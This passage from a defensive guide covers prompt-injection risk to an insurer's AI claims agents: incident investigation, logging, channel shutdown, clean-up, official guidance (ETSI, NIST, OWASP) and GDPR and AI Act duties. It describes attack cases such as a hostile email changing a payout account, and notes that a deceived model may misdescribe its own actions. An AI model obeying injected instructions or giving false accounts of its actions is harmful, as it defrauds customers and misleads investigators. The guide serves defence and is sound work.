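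A list of what was in an agent's context doesn't prove which item caused its action. If the context held 12 messages, an investigator can rerun the case on a test system, removing one message at a time and repeating each run. If the action stops happening whenever a particular message is missing, that is strong evidence that the message caused it. The result can still be uncertain if the vendor has changed the model since the incident.

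Failed actions are worth logging too. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, so a series of refused tool calls may reveal the attack before it succeeds. For the claims inbox, three failed attempts to open unrelated claims in one afternoon would be a good reason to alert someone.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga points out that the vendor keeps the record of a hosted agent's steps, while the customer holds the logs of the systems the agent acted on. He advises treating the agent's own account as a claim rather than as evidence. His company works in this area, but the advice is sound, because a model deceived by an email may describe its actions wrongly. The insurer should agree in advance how quickly the vendor will hand over its records.

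Organisations also need to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents they discover late. The same article reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. Neither case began with a hostile customer message, but both show how late an organisation may learn that an agent did something wrong. After delays that long, an insurer that deleted its logs after 30 days would have no logs of the incident left to examine.

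### Disconnecting one channel and cleaning up

The insurer needs a way to stop the AI system from reading a channel without closing the channel to customers. If its only option is to shut down the claims inbox, managers will hesitate while they look for proof. A switch that sends new email to a staff queue makes it easier to act on a suspicion.

A response to the changed payout account could run as follows:

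1. Send the contact form's enquiries to people, and turn off the agent's payout tool for every channel.
2. Hold payments to accounts the agent has changed since the suspicious message arrived.
3. Save copies of the message, the logs and the agent's notes where no AI system can read them.
4. Search the other channels for the same text, sender or bank account.
5. Contact the affected customers through details the agent could not have changed.
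6. Remove the message and everything derived from it from live databases, search indexes and memory.
7. Repeat the attack on a test system, and reconnect the channel only after the software check stops it.

People can take over from the agent only if the insurer has enough of them. At six minutes an email, 300 emails take 30 hours, or the full working day of about four employees. If the insurer moved those four to other jobs after installing the agent, it can't switch the agent off without leaving emails unanswered. It should practise the changeover and decide which messages can wait, such as a question about next year's cover, and which can't, such as a hospital's request about a patient.

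An attacker may also want to disable the AI system. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes joint advice from cyber agencies in the same five countries, issued after the May guidance. The agencies warn that someone could use a public-facing AI tool to exhaust an organisation's quota or budget. They advise critical infrastructure operators to keep manual fallbacks, and note that a spike in usage may also be a sign of exfiltration. The insurer could limit how much AI processing each sender can trigger, so that one person couldn't use up the day's capacity through the contact form.

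Clean-up takes longer than deleting the email. The sorter may have summarised it in a ticket, and the claims agent may have copied a false statement from the ticket into a note. If every copy carries an identifier, staff can find these records without having to search for reworded versions of the statement, which they may miss.

ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. This works well for an agent's instructions and settings, but much less well for a claims database. If the hostile message arrived 40 days ago, restoring a backup from before then would also erase the notes from about 12,000 later emails. The insurer will usually do better to remove the tainted notes one by one. It could also rebuild the agent's memory from verified claim records and discard the rest, which is a good reason not to keep the only copy of anything important there.

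### What the official advice agrees on

David C's post, ETSI's standard and the joint guidance agree that an agent should have only the access its task needs, that organisations should keep logs, and that some risk will remain. They differ more in how directly they deal with hostile messages.

David C's steps fit inbound channels best. He recommends safeguards outside the model and warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He also links to experiments, including Nasr and colleagues' tests of 12 defences. But he writes mainly for security professionals and does not say who in an organisation should accept the remaining risk.

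ETSI's standard is much better on organisational duties. Operators must test before deployment, keep an inventory, limit permissions, and maintain incident and recovery plans. But the standard mentions indirect prompt injection only in the introduction. It requires systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" without defining what counts as meeting that requirement, which is hard to reconcile with David C's view that indirect prompt injection may never be fully preventable. The standard mostly cites other guidance and frameworks, so it offers little evidence that a given requirement reduces successful attacks.

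The joint guidance covers agents in the most detail, including one that sorts support tickets and calls account tools. Its five main scenarios are invented, and it gives no success rates for its recommended measures. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They don't define "low-risk", and much of their advice concerns high-impact actions that an agent limited to such tasks would never perform. If the insurer took the restriction literally, it could not use a claims agent that reads medical records.

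OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the agencies list as further reading, ranks the hijacking of an agent's goal as the top threat and has separate entries for misused tools, abused privileges and poisoned memory. This makes it a good checklist for the insurer's tests. The list has no official force, and its ranking reflects practitioners' judgement rather than how often each attack happens.

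NIST is still working on security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, as part of a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project got that name in October 2026 because a presidential order now requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". That month, the project's page listed an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents.

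NIST's work on agent identity is further along. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and NIST set ten principles on 27 October. They include giving each agent its own identity and minimal, revocable access, separating what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and making access decisions that don't vary with the model's judgement. The checks on the insurer's payout tool apply the last of these principles.

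NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten principles. In an earlier post, it said that many of the underlying problems have troubled identity management for decades. This is mildly encouraging, because an organisation can begin with familiar measures such as separate accounts and short-lived passwords.

NIST's newest incident advice, published with two other US agencies on 16 October, gives ten practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker did instruct those. The distinction is reasonable for developers who study how their agents behave, but it leaves a gap for organisations that read outside messages. In the first hour of an incident, the insurer won't know whether a message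 caused the wrong payment, so it needs one procedure for both cases.

The six agencies published their practices five months before these, although National Law Review calls these the first government effort to tell designers and deployers how to reduce the risks of agents. More specific help may follow, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide and examine its guidance on logs. Participants in the workshop that led to those plans wanted clear responsibilities across vendors, which none of the current documents sets out in detail.

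### Legal duties

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to these systems when they handle personal data, and the UK's version imposes similar duties. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. It also requires regular testing where appropriate. A successful injection is not automatically a violation, because the law doesn't demand perfect protection. But an insurer would find it hard to defend letting an agent that answers strangers read every medical record if it knew that prompt injection had no complete fix.

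A personal data breach includes the unlawful alteration of data as well as its disclosure. A hostile email that changes a customer's bank details can therefore be a breach even if nobody outside sees a record. The insurer must notify the regulator without undue delay, and where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, as it probably would be with leaked medical records, the insurer must also tell the people affected. A vendor that processes the data for the insurer must report a breach to the insurer without undue delay.

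The identifiers in the logs also have a legal use, because three days is a short time to find out which customers a message affected. The breach rules don't cover a stolen price list that contains no personal data, but a contract may require the company to report the theft.

The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who try to change a system's use or output by exploiting its weaknesses. This plausibly covers prompt injection, although the article doesn't use the term. The main responsibility falls on the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. Deployers, who use the system, also have duties, including human oversight and keeping the logs under their control for at least six months.

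An EU law in force since July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The list includes software that filters job applications, so Article 15 would apply to hidden text in a CV. It also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Settling travel claims is probably outside the list, but the insurer should get advice if it starts using the same agent to set prices.

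ETSI notes that a system operator can become a provider under the Act by changing a system. An employer that heavily adapts a CV-screening tool should therefore check whether it has also taken on the vendor's duties.

### What the checks cost honest people

Most people who write to the insurer are customers with a problem, and each check makes some of them wait. A two-day hold on a new payout account is a nuisance for someone claiming for a suitcase, but it could be much worse for a traveller whose usual card has been stolen and who needs money for a hotel that night. The insurer needs an urgent route staffed by people, and must protect it as well as the standard route because thieves will also claim to be stranded.

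Filters add to the delay. At a false positive rate of 1%, about 1,100 of the inbox's harmless emails would wait for an employee each year.

The burden may also fall unevenly. A relative writing for a patient in hospital will use an address that isn't on the claim. Someone using translation or dictation software may produce phrasing that a detector flags as unusual. A customer with a disability may be unable to use the portal, so the insurer needs another way to confirm requests. It could call the number on file, which gives similar protection. It should also compare delays and rejections across languages and types of request, since an average can hide a small group that the system nearly always blocks.

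The joint guidance recommends monitoring users' prompts as well as the agent's actions. At the insurer, this would record every question employees ask the staff assistant, including ones that reveal a health problem or an inability to do part of the job. A manager could use this security log to judge their performance. Employees who expect that may go back to private chatbots, where the insurer has no log.

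The privacy team will want records deleted sooner than the security team will. A workable compromise is to keep identifiers, tool calls and approvals for a year, but the full text of messages and prompts for only 90 days. Only investigators should be able to read the full text, and the insurer should tell employees what it records and bar managers from using those records to assess them. The 90-day limit will lose some evidence. An investigator who learns of an attack after four months could still identify the message, but might need the original from the inbox to read it.

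### When to leave a channel unconnected

The joint guidance advises organisations to consider other solutions to repetitive work, including getting rid of low-value tasks. The insurer's contact form is a good candidate. If customers chose "new claim", "existing claim" or "change of address" from a menu, ordinary software could send most enquiries to the right queue. The insurer wouldn't need a language model to read the rest of the form, which would remove the path from the form to the claims agent.

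Voicemail is probably not worth connecting to an AI system. If it brings in 20 messages a day and the sorter saves two minutes on each, connecting it saves 40 minutes of work a day but lets anyone with a phone put text in front of the system. An employee can read the 20 transcripts instead. The claims inbox is probably worth connecting, with the limits described above, because an agent that saves four minutes on each of 300 emails a day saves 20 hours.

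Leaving a channel to people has risks too. Staff make mistakes, fall for fraud and get tired, and customers may wait longer. An employee with a full inbox might also paste the messages into a chatbot of their own. An AI system should therefore be compared with how staff actually work, including on busy days.

The insurer can let its staff assistant use the partner chat for only some questions. The assistant could search the chat for appointment times and missing documents, but look up bank accounts only in the verified partner records. A hospital that really has changed banks would have to wait for somebody to phone and confirm it.
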